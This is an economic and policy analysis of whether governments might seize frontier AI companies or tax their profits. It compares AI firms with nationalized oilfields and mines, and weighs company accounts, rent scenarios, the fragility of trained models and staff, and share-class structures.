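Of the predictors in these studies, a price boom points most clearly towards a seizure of AI companies. If their profits jump, the American government will be in much the same position as the government of a copper-exporting country in 1970. The comparison is imprecise because the studies compare a world price with its long-run average, and AI has no long-run price history. AI companies could also earn more by selling much more at falling prices. In theory, profit tempts governments to seize companies, so falling prices may not matter, but the studies have tested only prices.

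The division of gains supports the same conclusion. Duncan blames the wave of mine seizures on high prices combined with contracts that gave governments little of the extra profit, and Mahdavi thinks Iran nationalized its oil partly because Britain took so much of the gains. The US federal tax on corporate profits is a flat 21%, so the government's share does not rise in a boom. Americans may come to see this split as unfair if a few founders become enormously rich, although Congress can raise the rate without seizing anything.

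American institutions suggest that seizure is less likely. In the years these studies cover, the United States scored at or near the top of Polity's scales, and it has one of the world's oldest political regimes. But those scores don't measure how well Congress and the courts would restrain a president in 2026. Executive constraints would also offer less protection against a seizure that Congress itself wanted, because they limit what a leader can do alone. Sanders's proposal would be an act of Congress, and the legislatures of Iran and Chile both voted to nationalize. Mahdavi notes that Iran in 1951 had a low oil price and, for a country that was not a democracy, relatively strong executive constraints. Iran nationalized even though both conditions are associated with a lower chance of nationalization.

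The tendency of seizures to spread between countries also weighs against one for now, since no government has yet taken over a frontier AI company for its profits. An example from abroad might influence American politicians, but it would not make them safer from retaliation as it did for oil states, because most of these companies are based in the United States and have no foreign government to protect them. The condition of insecure leadership is harder to apply. A president who expects to lose the next election has a motive to find money quickly, but Congress decides how to spend it, so the money would be less useful to the president than oil income was to a ruler who controlled the treasury.

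The largest gap in the evidence is how often governments seize profitable companies owned by their own citizens, which is what Washington would be doing if it seized AI companies. Guriev and colleagues count only takings from foreign owners, as does Hajzler, and Duncan counts only projects with foreign finance. Duncan advises foreign investors to leave a large share of the ownership or profit in the host country, but he does not test whether domestic shareholders make a company less likely to be seized.

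The studies apply more directly to a foreign government that seizes an American AI company's local data centers. The owners would be foreign, the government might face few constraints, and its neighbors might have recently done the same. But the AI boom would also have to raise the value of the assets the government could take, and a data center without the company's models and customers may be worth much less than an oil well.

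## How large could AI profits become, and would governments need them?

In late 2026, a government seeking rents would find little to take from companies that specialize in frontier models. Anthropic roughly breaks even, and OpenAI's losses exceed its revenue. Their suppliers, above all the chip maker Nvidia, earn the large profits. The economic case for a seizure therefore depends on how much the AI companies will earn later, and on how badly governments will want the money by then.

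### Who earns money from AI today

Anthropic had to publish its accounts when it filed to go public in October 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from the amended filing that revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third, while an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly blamed computing capacity bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long-term contracts.

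The company also reports an adjusted profit of 15% of revenue for the third quarter, which excludes the cost of paying staff in shares and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. This figure overstates rent, because shares given to staff are a form of wages. Excluding only the donation charges, profit was about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue.

Anthropic's net loss looks far worse, at $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but most of it is an accounting effect. Franzen (2026) explains in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that the company had financed itself partly with notes that convert into shares, and the recorded cost of those notes rose as Anthropic became more valuable. In the first half, its operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used, partly because of when customers paid and when bills fell due.

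OpenAI has not published accounts of this kind, but it showed investors some figures in November. Its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, even though revenue rose by about half to $10 billion, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, notes that the loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay. Alphabet, the third large American developer, is very profitable, but its accounts mix AI models with search, advertising and cloud computing.

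The table compares the two specialists with two of the industry's suppliers. The supplier figures come from NVIDIA and from Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026).

| Latest quarter | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (chips) | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | 67 cents |
| Amazon Web Services (cloud) | $46.0 billion | $17.8 billion | 39 cents |
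| Anthropic (models) | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −3 cents |
| OpenAI (models) | $10.0 billion | −$10.9 billion, before pay in shares | −109 cents |

Nvidia's operating profit is almost three times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of it is a quasi-rent that repays years of research, but a company that keeps 67 cents of each dollar of revenue is surely also earning a large rent. The profit comes to $310 billion at an annual rate, or about 1% of American GDP, although Nvidia earns it from customers around the world. It is harder to tell how much of Amazon's cloud profit comes from AI, since the business sells much else.

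These profits are less secure than they look, because much of the money behind them comes from investment rather than from AI users. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, largely AI data centers. Over the past year, its spending exceeded the cash from its operations by $42.4 billion. Accountants spread the cost of a data center over several years, so most of that spending has yet to reduce Amazon's reported profit. The suppliers also finance their own customers. According to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, a group including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to put $26 billion into Anthropic's share sale. If investors stopped funding the model makers, Nvidia would lose part of its rent.

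The model makers are losing money overall, but their existing models may still be profitable. Like an oil company that has already paid to find its field, an AI company with a finished model pays only to run it for each answer. If it stopped developing new models, it could keep the difference between its prices and that running cost until customers moved to a rival's better model.

### Revenue, value added and rent

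Forecasts of AI's share of the economy often conflate revenue, value added and rent. Revenue is everything customers pay. Value added is revenue minus what the company buys from other companies, and GDP is the sum of value added across the economy. Rent is what remains of value added after subtracting wages, wear on equipment and a normal return on capital.

Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show how much revenue, value added and rent can differ. Revenue was $16.3 billion, and computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion, more than half of that. If Anthropic bought all of its computing and infrastructure from others, its own value added was at most $7.4 billion, and spending on outside marketing and other services would lower it further. Staff cost $3.15 billion. The company had an operating loss of $693 million, so it earned no rent in that period under ordinary accounting.

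If AI revenue equaled 10% of GDP, AI companies would still make up less than a tenth of the economy, because much of that money would go to chip makers, power companies and builders. A government that wanted the economic rent would have to work out who was earning it.

### Three possible sizes

Suppose AI revenue reaches 2%, 10% or 30% of American GDP, and 30% of that revenue is rent. The rent share is an assumption, well below Nvidia's current margin and well above anything OpenAI or Anthropic has earned. American GDP is roughly $32 trillion, and federal revenue is about 17% of it. The last two columns apply the ordinary 21% federal tax rate on corporate profits and Norway's 78% rate on oil profits.

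| AI revenue, share of GDP | Rent, share of GDP | Rent in dollars | Rent relative to federal revenue | Collected at 21% | Collected at 78% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6% | $190 billion | 4% | 0.1% of GDP | 0.5% of GDP |
| 10% | 3% | $960 billion | 18% | 0.6% of GDP | 2.3% of GDP |
| 30% | 9% | $2.9 trillion | 53% | 1.9% of GDP | 7.0% of GDP |

In the smallest case, the rent would be negligible compared with a budget deficit of about 6% of GDP. In the middle case, it would roughly cover the interest on the federal debt if the government took all of it. In the largest case, it would equal about three quarters of the current pre-tax profits of all American corporations, and politicians would find it very hard to ignore.

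An uncompensated seizure could add at most the difference between the whole rent and what a tax already collects. That difference is 0.5%, 2.4% or 7.1% of GDP with the 21% tax, but only 0.1%, 0.7% or 2% with a Norwegian rate. The state would gain that much only if it ran the companies as well as their owners did.

None of the three cases would make the US government as dependent on AI as the Saudi government is on oil. Oil supplied about 60% of Saudi government revenue in 2024, an amount equal to roughly a sixth of the country's GDP. If the US federal government collected 7% of GDP from AI on top of the 17% it collects now, AI would supply 29% of its revenue. To reach 60%, it would have to collect more than 25% of GDP from AI, unless its other revenue fell.

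At their third-quarter pace, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in $108 billion a year, about a third of 1% of American GDP. Their revenue would have to be six times as large to match even the smallest case, and almost ninety times as large to match the largest. But American companies sell to the whole world, whose GDP is about four times that of the United States, so a rent of 3% of American GDP would be less than 1% of the world's.

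Anthropic's share price gives a rough forecast of its profits. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading in November, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. They closed at just over $97, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, which implies a value of at least $1.7 trillion. If investors want a return of 7% a year, a company worth that much has to earn about $120 billion a year forever, or a little under 0.4% of American GDP, and more if the profits start late. Investors therefore seem to expect Anthropic alone to earn a large part of the 0.6% in the smallest case, but far less than the profits in the larger cases.

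Some economists start from much larger figures. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) assumes that the AI owner's rent is about an eighth of output in what it treats as a conservative case, a quarter if the rent grows with automation, and nearly half in the extreme case. It doesn't derive these shares from any company's accounts, and even the lowest is above the 9% in the table.

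### Will competition give the rents away?

AI companies could earn large rents because developing a frontier model is very expensive but serving it to another customer is cheap, which favors companies that already have many customers. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect this to produce natural monopolies, and observe that a handful of companies already dominate the world market. They also suggest that AI companies are deliberately charging low prices to grow, so current losses could be an investment in future market power. However, a price war between companies that never gain such power would produce the same losses.

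If a company's models do much of the work of designing their successors, the company with the best models also improves fastest, and a small lead may become one that no rival can close. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that this self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company would lose to its rivals without it. But this also implies that rivals might achieve it first, or at about the same time, in which case no company would have much of a lead.

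The case against large rents is that customers have alternatives. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the frontier, and most of them come from China. Suppose a frontier model does work worth $100 to a customer, an open-weight model does the same work less well, so that it is worth $60, and each costs $5 to run. A customer who pays only the running cost of the open-weight model gains $55, so the frontier company can charge at most $45, which is $40 above its running cost. If the open-weight model improves until its work is worth $90, the frontier company can charge at most $15. The customer then keeps $85 of the value, and the company has $10 left after running costs, which must cover research before any of it is rent.

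By this reasoning, the size of the rent depends on how much a lead of a few months is worth. That lead is probably already worth nothing for summarizing an email, but it may be worth almost the whole value of a software project that the older model can't finish. Frontier companies must keep finding harder work to sell, because competition will gradually remove the profit from easier work.

So far competition has slowed Anthropic's revenue growth only slightly. Sales rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, even though price cuts and discounts reduced the increase by about $600 million, by Nolan's account. That reduction is less than 4% of third-quarter revenue. But this was a period of fast growth, and suppliers could not always provide as much computing power as Anthropic wanted. Prices usually hold up well in a shortage.

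In a price war, Anthropic could lose customers quickly and still owe its suppliers. Usage-based sales made up 80% of its revenue in the first half, and many customers have made no long-term commitment. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter pace.

Growiec and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect the suppliers to do best even in the long run. In their framework, producing anything takes both physical capital, including chips and robots, and instructions from people or AI. When AI makes instructions abundant, physical capital becomes the bottleneck, and its owners collect most of the income. Output is *Y* = (α*K*^θ + (1 − α)*S*^θ)^(1/θ), where *K* is capital, *S* is instructions, and a negative θ means that neither input can easily replace the other.

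With the invented values α = 0.4 and θ = −1, one unit of each input produces an output of 1, and the owners of machines receive 40% of it. If AI then increases the supply of instructions sixfold while the number of machines stays the same, output doubles and the machine owners' share rises to 80%. The combined income of the human and AI suppliers of instructions falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

The framework assumes that each input earns roughly what it contributes, so it leaves out monopoly power. A company that controlled the only capable model could charge far more. Not all of the machine owners' income would be rent, either. If anyone can build another data center, competition will eventually bring the return down to normal, and a state that took part of that normal return would discourage building. Only owners of things that are hard to copy, such as a chip design or a site with a power connection,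 would keep earning a rent. Company accounts in 2026 fit this view better than the idea that a model is like an oilfield, and a politician seeking AI's rents today would find more of them at Nvidia than at OpenAI.

### How far governments depend on wages

A government with a sound budget can more easily leave a rent alone than one whose other revenue is shrinking. In the United States, income tax supplies about half of federal revenue and payroll taxes about a third. Since most taxable income is wages, taxes on labor probably supply around two thirds of the total. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, income taxes and social security contributions also bring in about half of all tax revenue. Wossnig puts taxes on labor in these countries at about a third of the cost of employing a worker.

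When AI replaces a worker, the money that went to employing them becomes profit or lower prices, which governments usually tax less than wages. Suppose a company employs someone at a cost of $90,000, of which $30,000 is tax. It replaces that person with an AI service that costs $28,000 to provide, including a normal return, and profits are taxed at 21%. The table compares a competitive price for the service, $40,000, with the price a near-monopolist might charge, $80,000. It ignores the tax on the AI company's own suppliers and staff.

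| Tax revenue from the job | Worker | AI at $40,000 | AI at $80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From wages | $30,000 | $0 | $0 |
| From the employer's extra profit | $0 | $10,500 | $2,100 |
| From the AI company's rent | $0 | $2,520 | $10,920 |
| Total if the AI company is domestic | $30,000 | $13,020 | $13,020 |
| Total if the AI company is foreign and pays no tax locally | $30,000 | $10,500 | $2,100 |
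| Total if the state takes the whole rent | $30,000 | $22,500 | $54,100 |

A domestic government loses the same $16,980 at either price, because a profit tax collects 21% from whoever has the profit. Taking the AI company's entire rent would far more than cover that loss at the higher price, but would not cover it at the lower price, where most of the gain goes to the employer. AI companies with strong market power would therefore be a much better source of revenue to replace the wage tax than AI companies that compete, and much more tempting to seize.

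The example probably exaggerates the loss in the United States. Federal taxes take only about a fifth of labor income on average. Corporate tax takes something like an eighth of corporate profits, well below the official 21%, because of deductions such as the immediate write-off of equipment. If a tenth of GDP moved from wages to profits, the federal government would lose roughly 2% of GDP in taxes on labor and gain 1.2% in corporate tax, a net loss of 0.8%. Taxes on dividends and capital gains would recover some of that. The worker in the example may also find another job and keep paying tax.

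Government spending could be a bigger problem than lost revenue, because people without wages would need another source of income. Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, or 10% of GDP. That is more than the whole rent in the largest of the three cases.

The opportunistic and desperate motives for seizing an oil company tend to arise at different times. With AI they might arise together, because the automation that raised AI companies' profits could also reduce the government's other revenue and increase its spending.

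### What the economic models find

*Public Finance in the Age of AI*, by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, examines how the tax system would have to change if machines eventually became able to do virtually all economically valuable work. In the first of two stages, AI displaces labor and the wage tax fails, but people still consume most of what the economy produces, so a consumption tax can become the main source of revenue. In the second, autonomous AI systems produce most of the output and absorb a growing share of resources, for example by building more of themselves. A tax on human consumption then reaches too little of the economy, and governments have to tax the AI systems directly.

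Korinek and Lockwood compare that second problem to harvesting a resource that grows. The more the state takes now, the less is left to grow, so the best rate depends on how much people value the future compared with the present.

Their first stage weakens the argument that governments would need to own AI companies, because a sales tax could keep the state solvent without it taking any shares. But a sales tax does not by itself provide an income to people who have lost their wages, and it would take only a small share of the income of founders who save most of what they earn. Voters might still want the companies' profits because they think it fair, even if the government did not urgently need the money.

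Growiec and colleagues give governments less reason to rely on existing taxes. They assume that machines and instructions are complementary, as described above, that AI remains aligned with human interests, and that ownership stays as unequal as it is now. Nearly all income would then eventually go to physical capital, so they think only policies that spread its ownership or its income could permanently reduce inequality. Examples include distributing capital to every citizen and financing a basic income from capital taxes. The basic income would not require state ownership.

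Wossnig simulates two cases, a country that owns its AI and a country that imports it. The model covers households, companies, a government and the rest of the world, and every payment made by one is received by another. Where the AI is domestically owned, the main problem is inequality. Taxes on wealth reduce the Gini coefficient of wealth (0 means complete equality and 1 means one person owns everything) from about 0.63 to about 0.15. Taxing income to pay for a basic income leaves it almost unchanged. The government's solvency depends on taxing enough, and hardly at all on whether the state owns the capital. This result weakens the fiscal case for seizure, though it assumes the government can collect the taxes.

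A country that imports its AI is in a worse position. Its companies pay the foreign owner a licence fee, which ordinary corporate profit taxes largely miss, and the owner can use the money to buy shares in local companies. In the simulation, foreigners end up owning about 70% of the country's capital when the rent stays at an eighth of output, and almost all of it when the rent grows. A tax charged in the customer's country can slow this transfer. In Growiec and colleagues' accounting, income that goes to a foreign owner likewise does as little for local households as income kept by an AI system that no person owns.

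Wossnig's figures depend on some strong assumptions. The simulation assumes that the economy always produces as much as it can, so displaced workers never cause a recession by spending less. It also assumes that shares sell at book value, whereas a real AI company's shares cost many times that, and the foreign owners would have to pay similarly high prices for other profitable companies. Most importantly, it assumes the size of the rent. It calculates what a country would lose by paying an eighth of its output to a foreign AI owner, but the rent may never come near that level if open-weight models keep prices low.

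Faster growth could also reduce any government's need for AI profits. If AI made the economy 50% larger while government revenue fell from 17% of GDP to 12%, the government would still collect about 6% more, and some public services would become cheaper to provide. Governments would be under the most pressure if AI replaced many workers without adding much to output and the savings went to companies they could not tax. For most countries outside the United States and China, those companies would be foreign.

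## Can an AI company be seized as an oilfield can?

When Venezuela took over the Orinoco oil projects in 2007, ExxonMobil could leave but could not take the oil with it. Even a badly run state company could keep pumping it for years. If a government seized a frontier AI company, much of the company's value could leave or fade within months. The table roughly compares such a company with an oilfield, a copper mine and an electricity grid.

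| | Oilfield | Copper mine | Electricity grid | Frontier AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it leave the country? | No | No | No | Data centers cannot, but staff can, and a model is easy to copy abroad |
| Loss of value without new investment | Output often falls by 5% to 10% a year | Slow, over decades | Slow, over decades | Fast, within months |
| Dependence on scarce staff | Moderate, since contractors sell many of the skills | Moderate | Low | High, but perhaps falling |
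| Can outsiders see the profits? | Partly, since output and prices are easier to check than costs | Partly | Mostly, where a regulator sets prices | Fairly well at a listed specialist, poorly inside a larger company |
| Are the owners foreign? | Often, in developing countries | Often, in developing countries | Sometimes | Mostly not in the United States, but almost everywhere else |

Visible profits matter because, as Sonin argued, governments have often taken over oil companies that they could not tax properly. Washington's motive of this kind for seizing Anthropic is weaker now that the company has to publish its accounts. But a company can move profits from a model more easily than profits from oil. It can license the model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, and tax inspectors have no world price for judging what the license is worth, whereas Norway's price board can at least compare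 one cargo of oil with another.

### What the state would hold

A state that seized Anthropic would get few buildings or chips, because Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other cloud providers own the data centers and chips that run its models (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026). Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026). The state would therefore take over rented capacity and the obligation to pay for it. Some of the power and data center agreements run for 20 years, and some require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity.

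To get the machines, the state would have to seize them from the cloud companies. A data center with a power connection is the part of the industry most like an oilfield, because it cannot move and takes years to replace. Its chips lose value much faster. Anthropic leases some of its equipment for five years, so its longest power contracts will outlast several generations of chips. A seized data center would earn only the going rate for computing. That rate includes a rent when capacity is scarce, as it was in 2026, but not the profits from the models.

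Cash would be the easiest thing to take. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, out of $141 billion it had raised. The $131 billion would pay for about a week of federal spending. It would also cover only about 15% of what Anthropic has promised to spend, mostly on computing. A government that emptied the account might therefore soon have to rescue the company.

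A government that seized Anthropic could not seize its customers, many of whom can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. By Kahn's account, the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver at the end of June, which was less than three months of sales. An oil state that loses its buyers, as Iran did in 1951, still has its oil to sell later, but an AI company that lost its customers for a year would probably need a new model to win them back.

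### Why a trained model loses value

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a company can copy at almost no cost. If a state took a copy and let the company keep the original, both would sell the same model, and competition between them would destroy much of the rent. To capture the rent, the state would have to stop the company from selling the model.

The state could then earn a great deal, but not for long. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.3 billion. A state that stopped all research could keep about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, before paying the remaining staff and other bills.

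In the earlier example, a frontier model could earn $40 above its running cost because the best open-weight model did the same work less well. If the open-weight model improves steadily and catches up after a year, that profit falls to zero and averages $20 over the year. The seized model therefore earns half a year's worth of its original profit in total. By comparison, an oilfield whose profit falls by 10% a year is worth more than five times its original annual profit, even if the government values each year's money at 10% less than the previous year's.

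A year may be too long an estimate. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a former employee of a frontier AI company who writes as jhallard expects a seized model to fall behind the best commercial models within three months, and says that within a year it might be worse than what hobbyists can run on their own machines. Anthropic's third quarter offers some evidence of how quickly customers respond to a better rival. Mowshowitz thinks its growth slowed partly because users disliked several of its models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. But revenue grew by almost half in those three months, so customers do not all leave as soon as a rival does better. The quarter is an imperfect test, because Anthropic was still developing new models.

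A model would keep its value longer if the government took over all the American frontier companies at once, since no domestic rival could then release a better one. Its price would depend mainly on how quickly foreign and open-weight models caught up. Seizing the whole industry would make more financial sense than seizing one company, but it would also provoke far more opposition.

This short life changes the comparison between taxing and seizing. In the earlier example, a company earned a rent of 100 a year and the state taxed it at 50%. If the company's only lasting asset were its current model, seizing the company would bring the state half of one year's rent, or 50, and nothing afterwards. The tax would also bring in 50 this year, and would keep bringing in revenue in later years. In a boom year with a rent of 400, each would bring in 200, but only the tax would continue. However large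 the boom, the state could not gain by seizing the company unless it also kept the research going.

### Would the staff stay?

The same example shows how much research the state would need to preserve. In a normal year, taxing was worth 500 to the state, while seizing was worth 100 immediately plus nine times the company's annual earnings after that. The state therefore gains by seizing only if it can keep the company earning more than about 44 a year, or 44% of what private owners would earn. In a boom year, that threshold falls to about 28%.

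Jhallard doubts that a government could keep the company at the frontier. Developers have no fixed method for building a better model, so much depends on a few researchers' judgment about what to try next. They can easily join a rival because California does not enforce non-compete agreements. Many are already rich enough to ignore a pay rise. Meta offered researchers pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars but had still not caught up with the leading companies when jhallard wrote in 2026.

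The essay imagines how the damage would spread. First, people would stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves from blame. Three or four senior researchers would resign within a month, and managers would have to reorganize the teams to cover the gaps. The next model would be late, customers would leave, investors would mark down the shares, and employees who came for the money would leave too. No government has tried this, so the sequence is informed speculation by someone who has worked in an AI company.

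In the essay, the military demands a model that will not refuse its orders, which offends researchers who care about safety. A government that wanted only revenue could leave the model's behavior alone and might keep more of those researchers. But underpaying the owners would also hurt staff, who receive much of their pay in shares. A seizure without compensation would take the savings of the people the government most needed to keep. Paying staff in full and other owners little might solve this, but the government would gain less and the other investors would be even angrier.

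Some oil states kept the staff they needed, as Saudi Arabia did at Aramco. AI researchers have more places to work than an oil engineer who knows one oilfield, but this advantage would shrink if the government took over every American frontier company. Researchers who quit would then have to join a new company, move abroad or leave AI.

A stronger reply is that the company may soon need fewer researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its AI agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) emphasizes that the agents' performance was uneven. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of complex tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that serves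 a model to its users. A government that wanted revenue would need that code to keep the service cheap and reliable.

The 46% covers only short tasks that people chose to hand over, so it does not mean that AI does nearly half of OpenAI's research. Choosing the right experiment may matter more than carrying it out, and OpenAI says that humans are still central to the work. But if the figure kept doubling every seven months, agents would soon complete nearly all tasks of this length, and they might then complete longer ones.

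Jhallard accepts that automation weakens the argument about staff. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but one in which 15 executives supervise automated research would look more like a defense contractor, which governments know how to deal with. Jhallard therefore suggests that a patient government might get more by waiting. A government that wants money would also have reason to wait, since the rents may be larger later.

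A seized company would still be hard to run with automated research. A state that replaced researchers with AI agents would depend less on staff and more on whoever supplied the computing power. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Rivals could automate their research too, so the seized company's models might become outdated even faster.

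### Profits and control

A share can carry a right to profits, a right to vote, or both, which complicates seizing a company through its shares, even though that seems simpler than taking its models or machines one by one. Most companies combine the two rights, but Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, separates them almost completely.

| Class of share | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
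|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, up to 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T (a single share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

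The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, whose task is to help balance profit against the company's public mission. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, argues that the government could gain control by seizing only the F and T shares. These shares carry no right to profits, so the government might owe far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation at which Anthropic then hoped to sell stock. Porcaro expects lawsuits and thinks a court might be skeptical of such a novel approach.

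The T share alone might not be enough, because the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing. The F share could also be fragile, because it disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If the government took the F share, the founders might try to cancel it by leaving, although Congress could presumably write a law to prevent that.

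Porcaro's method would suit a government that wanted to decide what Anthropic builds, but it would bring in no money directly. Any dividend approved by the government's chosen directors would go entirely to the holders of A and N shares. The government could make the company sell it services cheaply or pay it large fees, but those shareholders would surely sue.

Seizing A and N shares would instead give a state a claim on Anthropic's profits without control of the company. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic does not intend to pay dividends, and without control the state could not make it pay them. The state could sell the shares, but buyers would worry that it might seize them again. To collect the profits steadily, it would need control of the board as well as a large part of the A and N shares. At OpenAI it could get both control and a large stake from one owner, since the nonprofit that appoints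 all the directors also holds 26% of the stock.

A government could also try to take only the founders' wealth, which would please voters who resent AI billionaires but raise much less. Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million A shares, by Lichtenberg's account. The company has also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the total, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of about 17 billion shares. The founders together therefore own about a tenth of Anthropic, and they have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings. The rest belongs to large companies, investment funds, employees and the public.

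### What a host state can reach

A host state cannot take Anthropic's shares or board seats, because the company is American. It could seize a local data center, but the owner would probably be a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. Any copy of a frontier model stored there would soon be out of date, even if the government could decrypt it. The government could instead rent out the chips or use them to run open-weight models, but the United States restricts exports of advanced chips and might refuse to let it buy replacements.

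An oil company loses bargaining power to its host state once it has drilled its wells, a pattern called the obsolescing bargain. Host states gain less of this advantage over AI companies, which do most of their research at home and whose foreign customers want the next model as well as the current one. If a host state breaks its agreement with an AI company, the company can withhold the next model without abandoning much property.

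A host state can more easily tax sales. Several European countries already have digital services taxes, which apply to large internet companies' revenue from local users, even if the companies report little profit there. France introduced a 3% tax in 2019 and Britain a 2% tax in 2020. The British tax raised about £800 million in the 2024–25 financial year, less than 0.1% of government revenue. It applies to search engines, social media and online marketplaces, so Britain would have to extend it to cover most sales of AI models.

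A digital services tax works like a royalty on oil, since it ignores costs. Anthropic's third-quarter profit, before its donation charges, was 8% of revenue, so a 3% tax on sales would take more than a third of it. Nvidia, with a profit of 67% of revenue, would lose less than a twentieth of its profit. OpenAI would owe the tax despite its losses. The tax is therefore a crude way to capture rent, and customers may end up paying the tax themselves. Google and Amazon added charges for British advertisers and sellers after Britain introduced its tax. An AI company could do the same only if its customers had no cheaper alternative that was nearly as good.

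American retaliation also limits what host states can collect. Canada planned a 3% tax on digital services, with the first payments due on June 30, 2025. Trump broke off trade talks over it, and Canada dropped the tax the evening before the deadline. A small host state that wanted AI rents would face the same pressure. It might do better by acting with its neighbors, as oil exporters did in OPEC, or by helping its companies switch to open-weight models so that less rent leaves the country.

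### What the home state can reach

The American government can control almost everything that a host state cannot. It can change the law that governs the shares, replace the directors and give orders to the cloud companies. It can also collect rents that foreign customers pay, by taxing the company's profits or owning it. But many of the shareholders are its own citizens, who can vote and sue, whereas most of the people who lost money when Chile nationalized its copper mines lived abroad.

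Foreign buyers also have some influence over an American seizure, because they can stop buying. In June 2026 the American government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 after learning of a possible way around its safeguards. The Cairo Review predicts that such interventions will make Chinese open-weight models more attractive abroad, since Washington cannot switch them off. Foreign customers would probably worry even more about a model that the American government owned. If they left, the government would lose the part of the rent that came from abroad.

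China, the other main home state, has less need to seize a company because it can already direct private ones through licensing, procurement and access to computing power. Chinese officials also seem to share the concern about staff. The Cairo Review notes that Chinese policy documents stress pay, attracting talent and supporting private companies. It warns that a nationalized developer could lose its best researchers and fall behind even with privileged access to state computers.

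### Technology companies that states took in 2025 and 2026

The closest recent case to a seizure is that of Nexperia, a maker of basic computer chips owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. In September 2025 the Dutch government, as the host state, used a 1952 law to take emergency powers that let the minister block or reverse the company's decisions. A week later, an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive and put almost all the shares under a custodian's control. The government said it feared that production and technical knowledge would leave Europe. It did not claim the profits, so the motive was security of supply rather than revenue.

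The Dutch government soon found that it controlled only part of the business. Nexperia made many of its chips in Europe but sent about 70% of them to China for packaging. China blocked exports from the packaging plant, and carmakers began to run short of chips. The Dutch minister suspended the order in November, although the court's measures stayed in force. A country that seized an AI company's local operations could similarly find that it had no access to the company's next model.

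The United States acted as a host state towards TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In 2024 Congress passed a law to ban the app unless ByteDance gave up control of the American business, because it feared that China could use the app to collect data on Americans or influence them. In January 2026 a group of investors led by Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX took most of a new company that looks after American users' data and the recommendation algorithm. ByteDance kept just under 20% of that company, as well as the American advertising and shopping businesses, which bring in most of the revenue. A government that wanted the rents would have made ByteDance give up those businesses instead. However, Trump said in September 2025 that the government would collect a large fee for arranging the deal.

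## Has the United States taken companies or profits for revenue, and what does its law allow?

The American government has taken control of large private companies several times, but nearly always to fight a war or stop a financial collapse. The table lists the best-known cases and three in which the government took profits or sales revenue instead of a company.

| Target | What the government did | Main motive | Result for the treasury |
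|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, 1917 | Ran them for 26 months and guaranteed the owners an income | War | Loss of more than $1 billion |
| Steel mills, 1952 | Took formal control for eight weeks to prevent a strike | War | None |
| AIG, 2008 | Lent the insurer money and took almost 80% of it | Rescue | Gain of about $23 billion |
| General Motors, 2009 | Financed its bankruptcy and took 61% of the new company | Rescue | Loss of more than $10 billion |
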